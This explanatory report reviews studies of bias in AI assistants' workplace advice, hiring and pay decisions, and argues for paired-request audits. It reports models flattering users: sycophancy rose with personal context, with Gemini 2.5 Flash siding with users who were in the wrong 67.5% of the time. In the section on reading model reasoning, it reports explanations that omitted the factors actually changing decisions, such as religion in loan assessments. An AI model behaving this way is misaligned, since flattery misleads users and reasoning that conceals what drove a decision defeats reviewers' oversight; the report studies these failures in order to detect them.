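*Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured what 13 models, including some from 2026, leave out of open-ended advice. Tests that have an assistant choose from a fixed list cannot reveal these omissions. The study tested each model with no personal context, with a profile, with retrieved conversations, and with both. The profile covered ten attributes, including age, gender, profession, economic status and health.

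For one part of the study, they combined 100 requests for advice with 50 personas. They collected all the options that the models suggested for a request, about 20 on average, and marked which would be useful to each persona. They then measured how many of those useful options a model included:

| Model | No context | Profile | Retrieved conversations | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87.4% | 34.2% | 66.4% | 35.1% |
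| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.2% | 40.1% | 46.4% | 34.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.3% | 37.0% | 54.4% | 22.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 77.8% | 50.4% | 53.0% | 48.9% |

If 15 options would help an employee, GPT-5.4 would mention about 13 without context but only 5 with her profile. A short, well-chosen list may suit her better, so a lower score isn't always worse. But the omissions also varied with the user's gender, age and physical health, which is stronger evidence of unequal treatment. In the conflict with the manager, the model might never mention a formal complaint to some employees.

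The study also scored how well models avoided mentioning irrelevant personal details, with 100 meaning they never mentioned any. When given a profile, GPT-5.4-mini scored 97.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 26.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 10.7. When given retrieved conversations instead, all three scored above 98, probably because the software first checked whether a question needed any memory. Irrelevant mentions rarely made factual answers wrong. In the three models tested on standard knowledge and reasoning questions, a profile reduced accuracy by at most 4.3%.

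Personal context also made models more likely to agree with the user, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. This could matter in a dispute with a manager, where an employee may need to hear that she is partly at fault. When people were clearly in the wrong, Gemini 2.5 Flash sided with them 67.5% of the time without a profile and more often with one. *Recalling Too Well* found two to four times as much sycophancy on science questions with three dedicated memory systems as with ordinary chat history.

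An assistant can agree excessively without treating employees unequally. Wang, Wu and colleagues took 1,000 questions that had produced sycophantic answers and retested each under 20 different personal contexts. They classed the sycophancy as a general tendency for 57.8% of the questions and as specific to a profile for only 5.5%.

### Preferences applied in the wrong place

A remembered preference can suit one task but not another. An employee who likes jokes in everyday chat probably doesn't want them in a letter to a court. In *BenchPreS*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether ten models could apply preferences only where they were appropriate. They gave each of ten fictional users five preferences about matters such as tone, emojis and nicknames, along with many facts, and asked the models for messages in 39 formal situations. Human annotators had labelled in advance which preferences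 suited each situation.

The benchmark uses two rates, much like the two counts in the test about the manager:

- Misapplication rate = unsuitable preferences applied ÷ all unsuitable preferences
- Appropriate application rate = suitable preferences applied ÷ all suitable preferences

GPT-5.2 had the widest gap, applying 87% of the suitable preferences and 41% of the unsuitable ones. Gemini 3 Pro hardly distinguished between them, applying 89% and 86%. Every model could recall all the preferences when asked, so forgetting did not explain the errors. In the two model families that Yoon and colleagues compared with and without step-by-step reasoning, reasoning made the models apply more of both the suitable and the unsuitable preferences, so it did not solve the problem.

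These preferences were about style rather than identity, and applying them everywhere could embarrass any employee. But a model that can't leave out an emoji when writing to a bank may also fail to ignore the fact that a user has children when she asks about a manager.

### Whether memory is worth the risk

The best argument for memory is that good advice often depends on facts the user would otherwise have to repeat. In an example from OpenAI, someone asks what they need for automatic flash in underwater photography. ChatGPT gives a general checklist without memory, but with memory it names a trigger that fits the person's camera and housing. The benefit is real, though OpenAI chose the example to promote the feature. An employee who had already described her complaint in March would benefit in the same way.

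The experiments do not show whether memory does more good than harm. Wang, Wu and colleagues deliberately wrote past conversations that resembled the question but contained nothing that would answer it. Pulipaka and colleagues searched for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail. Across 18 models, the median failure rate was 53% in tests of whether irrelevant memories affected the answer and 97% in tests of sycophancy. Everyday rates are likely to be much lower, because these cases were chosen to cause failures.

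They also included 100 questions that required memory. Claude Opus 4.5 did best on these, while GPT-5.2 was best at avoiding the two failures. Performance on the memory questions was only weakly related to avoiding the failures, so a developer that tests only how well its assistant remembers will learn little about whether it can ignore what it remembers.

Memory is most useful for long projects, where an employee would otherwise have to repeat many facts. For a single delicate question, an employee loses little by turning memory off and typing in the two or three facts that matter.

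Only some of this evidence concerns the workplace. Career advice is one of ten subjects in the study by Wang, Wu and colleagues, employment is one of five in *BenchPreS*, and 81 of the 200 sycophancy questions in *PersistBench* involve professional beliefs. *From Personalization to Prejudice* (Gharat, Agrawal and Patro, 2025) and *Memories That Discriminate* are set entirely at work, but they study agents that help to hire people, not assistants that advise employees. None of these studies repeats one question about a manager while changing only the family status, past complaints or social background in the stored history.

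Irrelevant details changed answers on many subjects and in models from many developers, so they very probably affect workplace advice too. The size and direction of that effect are harder to predict, because they differed between models even on identical questions.

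## Testing how assistants judge candidates and employees

Researchers who test how assistants judge people have nearly always used job applications. In these tests, models released since 2024 have mostly favoured women.

### The résumé test

A résumé test is a paired test of hiring decisions, usually with the candidate's name as the cue. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports one on 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. The researchers invented four pairs of candidates for each of about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level US jobs. The candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. The model played a hiring manager and could answer only "yes" or "no" to whether it would offer a phone interview. A second set of pairs compared men with women.

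Most pairs received the same answer twice, so the result depends on the few that did not. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, gave different answers for 1,396 of 24,024 pairs. In 953 of these only the white candidate got an interview, and in 443 only the Black candidate did. The gap in interview rates is therefore:

(953 − 443) ÷ 24,024 ≈ 0.021, or 2.1 percentage points

If the names had made no difference, each group would have won about 698 of the split pairs, with a standard error of about 19, so chance cannot explain the result. The gap was 1.6 points in the field experiment with human employers that Gao and colleagues copied.

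Newer models behaved differently. These five show the range, with gaps in percentage points:

| Model | Race | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.1 for white candidates | 1.9 for men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | No clear gap | 5.8 for women |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.0 for Black candidates | 2.1 for women |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.4 for Black candidates | No clear gap |
| GPT-5.4-mini | No clear gap | No clear gap |

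None of the models from 2024 or later significantly favoured white or male candidates, and 10 of the 12 that Gao and colleagues tested for gender favoured women.

Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models, but only one of their models dates from 2023. Another test of the same model family had the opposite result. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) notes that the 2024 benchmark JobFair found GPT-3.5 biased against men in all the industries tested. A model's age is therefore not enough to predict which gender it will favour.

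Separate averages for race and gender can also hide how a model treats particular combinations of the two. *Before a Human Reads the Name* cites a test with about 361,000 résumés in which a GPT model gave higher scores to women but lower scores to Black men.

### Adding company details and strict selection

Gao and colleagues told the models little about each job beyond its title, employer and location. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether models that look fair in short prompts remain fair in more realistic ones. They used 111 real information technology résumés and changed the names to suggest a different race or gender. Every prompt contained one of four instructions against discrimination, ranging from a brief reminder of the law to a detailed statement of fairness principles. In the short prompts, the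 models selected candidates from the different groups for interviews at nearly equal rates.

The researchers then added the employer's name and location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. In some versions they also told the model to accept only candidates in the top 10%. Gaps in interview rates reached 12 percentage points. Mistral Small 24B's gap in favour of Black candidates, for example, grew from 2 points to 11. Wherever a bias appeared, it favoured Black over white candidates and women over men, though the gender gaps were generally smaller.

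Small changes to the prompt could make a gap appear or disappear. These are the race results for GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude, using details about Meta as the employer:

| Prompt | Gap in favour of Black candidates |
|---|---|
| Short prompt, yes or no | Close to zero |
| Company details, yes or no | 6 to 9 points |
| Company details, reasons before the decision | No measurable gap |
| Company details, reasons first, top 10% only | The gap returned |

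In the last test, Karvonen and Marks used Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of Claude 4 Sonnet because the newer model rejected nearly everyone. All the figures above are averages over the four instructions against discrimination. With some individual instructions, the gap reached 15 points.

Karvonen and Marks also added membership of an alumni network to anonymous résumés, either at a historically Black institution such as Howard University or at a mostly white one such as Georgetown. The open models favoured candidates linked to the historically Black institutions. Race was probably part of the reason, because the gap shrank when the researchers edited the signal for race out of the models' internal state, though a university can also suggest prestige or region.

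A 12-point gap matters more when an employer is selective. If an assistant recommends 92% of one group and 80% of another, the second group's rate is 87% of the first's, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. If it recommends 22% and 10%, the ratio is 45%, which fails the rule.

Karvonen and Marks used résumés from one field, left out full job descriptions and always told the models not to discriminate. The models they tested are also more than a year old. The 12-point gap is therefore a poor estimate for any particular employer today. But the experiment is a good reason for employers to test an assistant with the exact instructions, company description and selection rate they plan to use.

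### A Japanese employer and different job adverts

Hoffstedde and colleagues tested whether models would still favour women when the whole task was in Japanese. Women hold only about 11% of management posts in Japan, so a model that had learned local patterns might prefer men. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite 60 real US résumés in the standard Japanese format. They paired each résumé with 12 men's and 12 women's first names, always with the surname Sato. Five models then scored the candidates from 1 to 10 for jobs in finance and healthcare, ranging from secretary to doctor.

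Women scored 0.162 points higher than men on average. Scores were whole numbers, so this is roughly equivalent to giving one woman in six an extra point. The preference was strongest in GPT-4o and nearly as strong in Claude Sonnet 4.6, but not statistically significant in Llama 3.3 70B. Women also scored 0.141 points higher for fit with Japanese workplace culture. The careers in the résumés were still American, so the study is better evidence of how models behave when working in Japanese than of how they would judge typical Japanese applicants.

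The wording of a job advert can affect the result too. Kitahara and Yamaguchi wrote two adverts for each of 20 jobs. One welcomed candidates from underrepresented backgrounds, while the other asked for things like "seamless cultural fit" and a "polished professional style". Six small open models played a recruiter and rated from 1 to 10 how strongly they would recommend the job to each candidate:

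| Candidate | Inclusive advert | Cultural-fit advert |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 8.45 | 6.25 |
| Hispanic | 8.38 | 6.41 |
| Asian | 8.26 | 6.69 |
| White | 7.16 | 6.16 |

White candidates scored lowest on average with both kinds of advert, but their disadvantage relative to Black candidates fell from 1.29 points to 0.09. The bias did reverse in some results. With the cultural-fit adverts, Mistral 7B rated non-white candidates 1.27 points below white ones. The direction also changed between adverts when the models played job seekers and rated their interest in applying. Models playing Black job seekers gave the inclusive adverts higher ratings than models playing white ones did (8.48 against 8.11), but gave the cultural-fit adverts lower ratings (6.88 against 7.42).

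In a similar experiment on gender, women scored slightly below men (6.72 against 6.85) when the advert used words such as "competitive" and "decisive", but above men (7.53 against 7.11) when it used words such as "collaborative" and "supportive". Kitahara and Yamaguchi found that the change in women's scores was statistically significant, but they did not test the gaps between women and men.

These experiments probably exaggerate what would happen with real applicants. The recruiter prompts stated the candidate's race or gender outright and gave no work history, so the model had almost nothing else to base its judgment on. A full résumé would give it better reasons to prefer one candidate to another.

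### Older applicants and repeated rejection

The clearest bias that Bone and colleagues found was against older applicants, although race and gender have received most of the attention. They had ten open models choose between two candidates for jobs in 76 occupations, and changed one candidate's graduation date to make that person appear either under 35 or over 45. After post-training, all ten models chose the older version less often, by 1.2 to 12.7 percentage points. Most also leaned towards Black and female candidates.

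A graduation date is a less precise cue than a name. If two people list the same jobs but one graduated 20 years earlier, the earlier graduate may seem to have progressed more slowly. Some of the gap in treatment could therefore reflect an inference about career progress rather than bias against older workers, although the applicant loses the interview either way.

Models can express one view about age and act on another. *BiasLab* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asked ten models in 12 languages how far they agreed with pairs of opposite claims, such as one favouring older workers and one favouring younger workers. All ten leaned towards the claims that favoured older workers and those that favoured female managers. These were not the same ten models that Bone and colleagues tested, so the results do not prove that any one model contradicts itself. Still, employers should not take a model's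 stated opinion of older workers as evidence of how it will choose between applicants.

Bone and colleagues also asked whether different models reject the same people. If they do, an applicant whom one employer's assistant rejects may do no better elsewhere. The researchers counted a candidate as systematically excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose that person less than half the time. The share of such candidates was 5.6% before post-training and 17.3% after. If each model had independently had a 50% chance of rejecting a given candidate, at least nine would have done so about 1.1% of the time (11 ÷ 1,024).

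Most of the extra agreement seems to come from qualifications. After post-training, qualifications explained 16.5% of the variation in decisions, up from 9.3%, while race, gender and age explained 1.6%, up from 1.5%. In contrast, *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) reports that, across 29 models and 177 occupations, models with post-training were far more sensitive to a candidate's identity than those without it. The results may differ partly because that study stated candidates' identities explicitly, whereas Bone and colleagues relied on names and dates.

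The models systematically excluded 20.1% of older candidates, compared with 14.5% of younger ones with the same qualifications. Several models can fairly reject the same candidate for being weaker, but this difference was due to age. The percentages don't estimate how many people would be unable to find work, because all ten models compared a given candidate with the same rival, while a real applicant would face different competitors at each employer.

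Many employers already use the same screening software. According to Gao and colleagues, virtually all Fortune 500 companies use software from Workday. In June 2026, a federal judge in California ruled that Workday must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. The ruling does not establish that the software discriminated.

Human recruiters may fail to correct a biased recommendation. Kitahara and Yamaguchi cite an experiment in which 528 people screened résumés with help from a simulated AI that preferred candidates of a particular race. Even when the bias was moderate, participants followed the AI's recommendations up to 90% of the time.

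### More likely to be hired, but for less pay

A model can prefer women when deciding whom to hire and still suggest paying them less. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) gave seven models 120 résumés and asked how qualified each candidate was, whether to hire them and what total pay to offer. They signalled gender with either a typical man's or woman's name or a neutral name followed by pronouns. The paper was published in April 2026 but comes from a 2024 master's thesis and covers models of that period, such as GPT-4 and Llama 2.

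Averaged across the models, women were about 14% more likely than men to get the job, and most models also rated them as more qualified. Yet all the models except GPT-4 and Gemini recommended less pay for women on average. The gap was under 3 cents per dollar across all industries, but reached 11 cents in the worst case, Mistral's offers for consulting jobs. The models answered each question separately, so the lower pay recommendations did not cause the preference for hiring women.

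*Before a Human Reads the Name* has more recent evidence of the same kind of pay gap, although its models are also fairly old. The researchers added details suggesting different genders and ethnic groups to 2,484 anonymous résumés, then had five models estimate a salary, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior HR expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was 0.98% to 2.82% higher for men. GPT-4o mini, acting as an ordinary recruiter, estimated $899 more for men on average.

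The versions also differed in how they described the candidate. A man might be "decisive" and a woman "empathetic", in line with how people often describe men and women. To isolate the effect of these descriptions, the researchers used the same ones for the male and female versions of 300 résumés and changed only the name, title and pronouns. Three of four models still estimated more for men when acting as an ordinary recruiter, but only one did so when acting as a senior expert. Where these identity cues had a detectable effect, they accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the original gap, and the descriptions accounted for the rest.

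### Reference letters, reviews and disputes

There is little evidence about how assistants judge current employees. There appears to be no published paired test in which an assistant writes a performance review, decides whom to promote or recommends discipline for otherwise identical employees. The closest evidence comes from reference letters, feedback to students, assessments of research papers and advice about conflicts.

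Kitahara and Yamaguchi cite a 2023 study by Wan and others, in which models wrote reference letters with warmer and less achievement-focused language for women than for men. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, the reasons models wrote for their hiring recommendations showed a similar difference. But most of that difference came from descriptions already in the résumés, and names, titles and pronouns alone rarely had a significant effect. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) reports no broad gender difference in such language when models wrote whole résumés in German.

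These are different kinds of writing, so the later results do not show that reference letters are now fair. But they suggest that managers should check their own notes. If a manager describes a woman as "supportive" and a man with the same record as "a leader", an assistant may write quite different letters for them even if it ignores their names.

The closest comparison to performance reviews is feedback on students' work. In *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics*, Du, Borchers and Cukurova (2025) changed gender cues and compared the models' feedback. Only the GPT and Llama models responded to explicit cues. Feedback tended to be more controlling when the cues were female and more supportive of the learner's independence when they were male. A similar difference in performance reviews could affect how much freedom employees have to decide what to work on, but nobody has shown that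 the difference carries over from students to staff.

Tests with research papers are relevant because the model judges a piece of work rather than a career history. *Prestige over merit* (2025) audited nine models and found that authors from highly ranked institutions had a strong and consistent advantage. Gender had a smaller effect that varied between models. Some biases that were faint in the final ratings were clearer in the probabilities the models gave to each possible rating. Similarly, two employees might both receive 4 out of 5 even though the model came closer to giving one of them a 3.

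The best evidence on disputes comes from GAMA-Bench, a benchmark built from 1,298 conflicts and introduced in *Harsher on Male?* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2026). In each conflict, the user describes something they did wrong and asks for advice, once beginning with "I am a man" and once with "I am a woman". Some conflicts are between partners, and others are public, such as bullying at work or taking credit for a colleague's work. *Harsher on Male?* tested ten models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro, and used another model to measure how each answer treated the user.

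| Difference in the answers | Between partners | Public conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Placed all the blame on the user | 23 points higher for men | 6 points higher for men |
| Share of the answer spent correcting or accusing the user | 14 points higher for men | 9 points higher for men |

Women also received more sympathy for the same behaviour. The public conflicts are a cleaner comparison because only the user's gender changed. In the conflicts between partners, changing the user from a man to a woman also changed the partner from a woman to a man, so a model could have been responding to either person's gender.

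All ten models blamed men more in public conflicts, with a gap of 2.6 points for GPT-5.4 and 11.3 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The differences do not seem to depend on which model is the evaluator. When Si and colleagues replaced Gemini 3 Pro with GPT-5.4 as the evaluator, the direction of the difference stayed the same in 97.5% of the comparisons.

This result applies most directly to an employee who has behaved badly and asks an assistant what to do. The public conflicts also include false accusations and disputes over emergency resources, so the averages are not specific to work. A manager who asks how to discipline someone is describing another person's conduct, which may lead the model to respond differently.

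Hiring tests cannot show how assistants judge existing employees either. Recent models have often favoured women when choosing whom to hire, but several have favoured men when estimating salaries. The first task resembles choosing whom to promote and the second resembles setting a pay rise, and a single annual review may affect both promotion and pay.

Testers could examine this directly by giving an assistant the same targets, results and colleagues' comments under different names. They could then ask it to write a review, give a rating, recommend a pay rise and decide on promotion. Some of the records should be hard to judge. In GAMA-Bench the gender gaps tended to narrow as the misconduct became more serious, so a test of only excellent and terrible employees might miss a bias that affects those in between.

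### How one model can be biased both for and against women

Two models were biased towards women in hiring tests but against them in pay advice. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave women higher scores than men in the Japanese hiring test, and Llama 3.3 70B was more likely to choose women for interviews in the test by Gao and colleagues. Both models recommended lower pay to women than to men in the audit by Born and colleagues.

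An assistant can favour women when choosing whom to interview and still suggest lower salaries for them, because one decision does not determine the other. For instance, the salaries people discuss in raw text reflect a real pay gap, while training against discrimination may have pushed hiring decisions towards women.

A bias against men in interview recommendations and a bias against women in pay do not cancel out, because they harm different people and one person's loss does not make up for another's. Suppose an assistant recommends interviews for 52% of women and 50% of equally qualified men, then suggests $2,000 less pay for each woman who gets the job. Out of every 1,000 male applicants, 20 miss an interview they would have had at the women's rate, and every woman hired may lose $2,000.

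The choice of cue can also change the result. According to *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Tonneau and colleagues used 14.8 million prompts to compare different ways of signalling the same group. The cues changed the models' answers in only partly overlapping ways, so both the size and the direction of a measured bias depended on which cue the testers chose. A finding that a model favours women is useful only if it also specifies the task, the cue and the model:

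| Task | Cue | Models | Who had the advantage | Size | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide on an interview | Name | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Men; white candidates | 1.9 points; 2.1 points | Gao and colleagues |
| Decide on an interview | Name | Models from 2024 to 2026 | Women and Black candidates, or no clear gap | Up to 5.8 points; up to 3.0 points | Gao and colleagues |
| Decide on an interview, with company details or strict selection | Name | GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini 2.5 Flash and open models | Women; Black candidates | Up to 12 points | Karvonen and Marks |
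| Score a candidate in Japanese | First name | Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Women | 0.16 on a 10-point scale | Hoffstedde and colleagues |
| Match a candidate to a job | Stated race | Six small open models | Non-white candidates | 1.1 to 1.3 points out of 10 with inclusive adverts; 0.1 to 0.5 with cultural-fit adverts | Kitahara and Yamaguchi |
| Choose between two applicants | Graduation date | Ten open models | Younger applicants | 1.2 to 12.7 points | Bone and colleagues |
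| Set pay for a new employee | Name or pronouns | Seven models from 2024 or earlier | Men, except with GPT-4 and Gemini | Under 3 cents per dollar overall | Gerszberg and colleagues |
| Estimate a salary from a résumé | Name, title, pronouns and descriptions | Five models, including GPT-4o mini | Men | 1.0% to 2.8% | *Before a Human Reads the Name* |
| Advise a user who behaved badly in public | Stated gender | Ten models, including GPT-5.4 | Women | Full blame 6 points lower | Si and colleagues |
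| Review, promote or discipline an employee | Any | None found | Unknown | Unknown | None |

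## Why the differences stay hidden

Researchers found most of the differences described so far by sending models thousands of paired requests. Employees and managers don't do this in ordinary use, so an assistant could treat people unequally for years without anyone noticing.

### One plausible answer at a time

An employee who asks an AI assistant what salary to request gets one figure. To know whether her gender affected it, she would have to see what the assistant would have told a man with the same record, and nobody generates that answer. Asking a male colleague what he was told is a poor substitute, because his experience and wording will differ from hers and the model's output also varies randomly. A rejected job applicant sees even less, and may not know whether software scored the application.

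Each answer also looks reasonable by itself. If a job pays between $110,000 and $140,000, asking for $120,000 and asking for $126,000 are equally sensible. The fault is the difference between the two answers, so someone who sees only one of them cannot find it.

Even a bad answer is unlikely to make a user suspect unequal treatment. *When 'I think' costs you* (Dobson, 2026) quotes Katherine Van Koevering, who studied softened and direct requests, as saying that some responses were so bad she couldn't believe the model would suggest them. She could compare responses to both kinds of request, but a user who saw only the bad one would probably blame the assistant in general or their own prompt.

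### How many pairs it takes

Suppose an assistant approves or rejects applications, and testers send it each application with and without a cue. In 8% of pairs it approves only the version with the cue, and in 5% only the version without. The cue therefore raises the approval rate by three percentage points.

McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes-or-no outcomes, ignores the other 87% of pairs and compares only the two kinds of split pair. If *b* is the share of pairs that split one way and *c* the share that split the other way, the number of pairs needed is approximately:

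*n* = [1.96 × √(*b* + *c*) + 0.84 × √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²)]² ÷ (*b* − *c*)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, which means that a cue with no effect would produce a false alarm in one test out of 20. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the test would detect a real difference of this size four times out of five. In this example, *b* + *c* is 0.13 and *b* − *c* is 0.03:

*n* = [1.96 × √0.13 + 0.84 × √0.1291]² ÷ 0.0009 ≈ 1,130

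With 1,130 pairs, we would expect about 147 to split, with about 34 more going one way than the other. Chance alone typically produces a gap of about 12 (√147), so a gap of 34 stands out. With 100 pairs, we would expect 8 to split one way and 5 the other, and that gap of 3 is smaller than the 3.6 that chance alone typically produces. A test that small would miss the difference about 87% of the time.

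Detecting smaller differences takes far more data. If 13% of pairs still split but the difference is only 1.5 points, testers need about 4,530 pairs. Checking many cues also raises the number of pairs needed, because each extra test adds a chance of a false alarm. A tester who checks 20 cues and divides the 5% significance level equally among them needs about 2,150 pairs per cue to detect the original three-point difference.

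No manager will notice a difference like this from experience. Someone who screens 50 applicants a year would need more than 22 years to see 1,130 of them, and would see only one version of each. But across a labour market where 100,000 applicants have the cue, a three-point difference means 3,000 extra approvals.

### What routine checks miss

Few companies publish details of how they check their assistants, so it is hard to say how thorough the usual check is. The simplest kind scans for offensive content, which models do produce. Dobson cites a UN News article about researchers who asked models to complete sentences that began with a person's gender. About one in five completions was sexist or misogynistic. But a filter for offensive words would not flag a list that puts parental leave third, or a cover letter that is slightly too plain.

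A more careful company will compare groups it already knows about, usually by gender and race. Arcuschin and colleagues observe that most bias tests depend on people choosing the categories in advance. Such tests can miss the cue that matters if it isn't on the list. For example, tests that changed only a name missed the effects of softened phrasing and of African American English.

Companies that check real decisions also need to know which group each person belongs to, which they may not have recorded. This problem has come up in *Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit in which job applicants say that Workday's screening software discriminated against them. More than 15,000 people have joined the age discrimination claim. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday says the applicants' expert did not analyse age because the data obtained for the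 case did not include it. Paired tests avoid the problem because the testers invent the applicants and choose their ages.

### Why companies may not look or publish

A company that tests for bias and finds some has to delay the product, pay for a correction or carry on knowing about the fault. An employer that tries to undo an unequal result also risks being sued by the people who did well, as New Haven was after it threw out the results of its firefighters' exam.

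What a company knows can also count against it in court. On 29 May 2026 the judge handling disputes over evidence in *Mobley* ordered Workday to produce documents it had prepared for federal agencies that monitor equal employment. She considered them relevant to what Workday knew about possible differences between groups, according to *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, a summary by Maatman, Brown and Underwood of the law firm Duane Morris.

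But the judge refused to make Workday hand over the data from its bias tests. Attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had selected it for the purpose of legal advice and the company had not given it to a regulator. Workday had mentioned the tests in a public fact sheet, but the judge ruled that disclosing their existence did not waive the privilege. Maatman and colleagues advise other companies that use AI in hiring to put lawyers in charge of their bias tests to get the same protection.

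Companies might test less if applicants could use every result against them, and a private test can still lead to a correction. But this secrecy also lets a vendor advertise that it tests for bias when neither its customers nor the people its software evaluates can check what it found.

Responsibility is also divided between the vendor, which has the software, and the employers, which have the applicants. Workday says that more than 11,500 organisations use its software and that each customer switches on and configures the disputed features itself. The judge found that Workday did not control its customers' applicant data, although some customers, when asked for the data, had told the applicants' lawyers to get it from Workday. Strydom (2026) explains in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings* that in July 2026 the court also rejected the argument that Workday possessed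 the data because it was on Workday's servers. Strydom, who writes for a New Zealand consultancy, concludes that an employer who wants to show that its screening is fair will need its own evidence. This gives employers a good reason to run tests, but not to publish the results.

### Why reading the model's reasoning is not enough

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so a reviewer might hope to tell whether gender or religion influenced a decision simply by reading it.

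Arcuschin and colleagues give an example in which a model's explanations did not reveal a difference in treatment. Claude Sonnet 4 assessed two loan applications with identical finances, which differed only in one sentence about the applicant's religion. It rejected one on the stated grounds that the applicant's debts were too high relative to income, and approved the other on the grounds that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same debts. Neither explanation mentioned religion, and a loan officer could have written either of them. Over 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often.

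To find such cases without guessing the factors themselves, the researchers automated the search:

1. Software sorts the applications into ten groups of similar ones and picks three from each. A language model reads these 30 and suggests factors that might affect a decision, without seeing any of the tested model's answers.
2. For each factor, a model writes two versions of every application, one that emphasises the factor and one that removes or reverses it. Another model discards factors whose two versions differ in other ways as well. This step eliminated 42% of the suggestions.
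3. The tested model decides on both versions, starting with about 200 applications and doubling the number at each stage. The software drops factors that have almost no chance of reaching significance and stops early when the evidence is already strong, which saves about a third of the cost.
4. McNemar's test compares the two kinds of split pair. The researchers divided the 5% significance level by the number of factors tested.
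5. A further model reads the reasoning in the split pairs. If more than 30% of it gives the factor as a reason, the search drops the factor, because the model has been open about it.

They ran the search on seven models from 2025, with decisions about job interviews, loans and university admissions. These are some of the factors that changed decisions but mostly went unmentioned:

| Factor | Decision | Rise in approval rate | Models |
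|---|---|---|---|
| Proficient English | Loan | 2.1 to 4.8 points | Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 3 27B, Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Formal writing | Loan | 3.3 to 4.4 points | Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 3 27B |
| Ability in Spanish | Interview | 4.0 points | QwQ-32B |
| Cues that the candidate is a woman | Interview | 2.8 to 5.1 points | Five of the seven |
| Cues that the candidate is Black | Interview | 2.7 to 5.1 points | Five of the seven |

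The findings about English and formality matter most here, because a standard test of gender and race would not have looked for them. They are also less consistent. Language and tone did not have the same effects in all three kinds of decision, so the fact that formal writing helped a borrower does not mean it will help a job applicant.

Across the three tasks, all 22 findings about gender favoured women, and all 21 about race or ethnicity favoured minorities. The 43 findings are not independent, because the search often tested one bias in several ways. Claude Sonnet 4's interview decisions alone supplied four of the gender findings, from different cues such as pronouns and first names. The interview task also used only one job description, for a software engineer. Still, the direction matches most recent hiring tests, and it shows that a hidden bias need not disadvantage the group testers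 worry about most.

Models did mention many other factors that affected their decisions, such as how close a candidate lived to the job. How often they did so varied: GPT-4.1 cited one factor related to race in 6% of its ordinary responses, while Grok 4.1 Fast cited it in 67.5%. But mentioning a factor doesn't guarantee fair treatment. Grok sometimes noted an applicant's background and called it irrelevant to the loan. The search counted this as a mention, so it could have dropped a factor that was still changing decisions.

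The search itself misses some biases. When the researchers secretly instructed a model to favour or penalise particular factors, the search caught 85% of these planted biases and identified the direction correctly every time. It can only test factors that a language model suggests, and its checker agreed with human judgements 84% of the time about what the reasoning mentioned. Both problems are more likely to make the search miss a real bias than report a false one.

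A statement like "she was rejected because of her name" in a model's reasoning is worth investigating. But a reviewer learns very little from a sensible paragraph about debt or experience, because the model might have written an equally sensible one for the opposite decision. To find out whether the name mattered, the reviewer has to compare the model's decisions on two versions of the application that differ only in the name.

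### Whether it takes a scandal

Unequal treatment that users cannot see and companies do not publish might surface only through scandal. The best-known supporting case is a recruiting tool that Amazon abandoned. The tool predates AI assistants and worked differently, but its bias stayed hidden for some of the same reasons.

Dastin (2018) described Amazon's recruiting tool in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, a Reuters report based on accounts from five people familiar with the project. Starting in 2014, an Amazon team in Edinburgh built 500 models for particular jobs and locations. The models rated applicants from one to five stars and learned from ten years of résumés, mostly from men. They marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. They also favoured verbs more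 common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

Amazon realised by 2015 that the ratings for technical jobs were not neutral. It edited the models to ignore the particular terms, but could not rule out that they would discriminate in other ways. The models also often recommended unqualified people. Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017, but the public did not learn of the tool until October 2018. The company said that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at the tool's recommendations.

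Amazon's own staff had found the bias about three years before the press made it public, and it might never have come out without those five people.

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, filed *Mobley v. Workday* in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's tools and was rejected every time, in some cases within hours, according to Black Information Network's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). The speed made him suspect that no person had read his applications.

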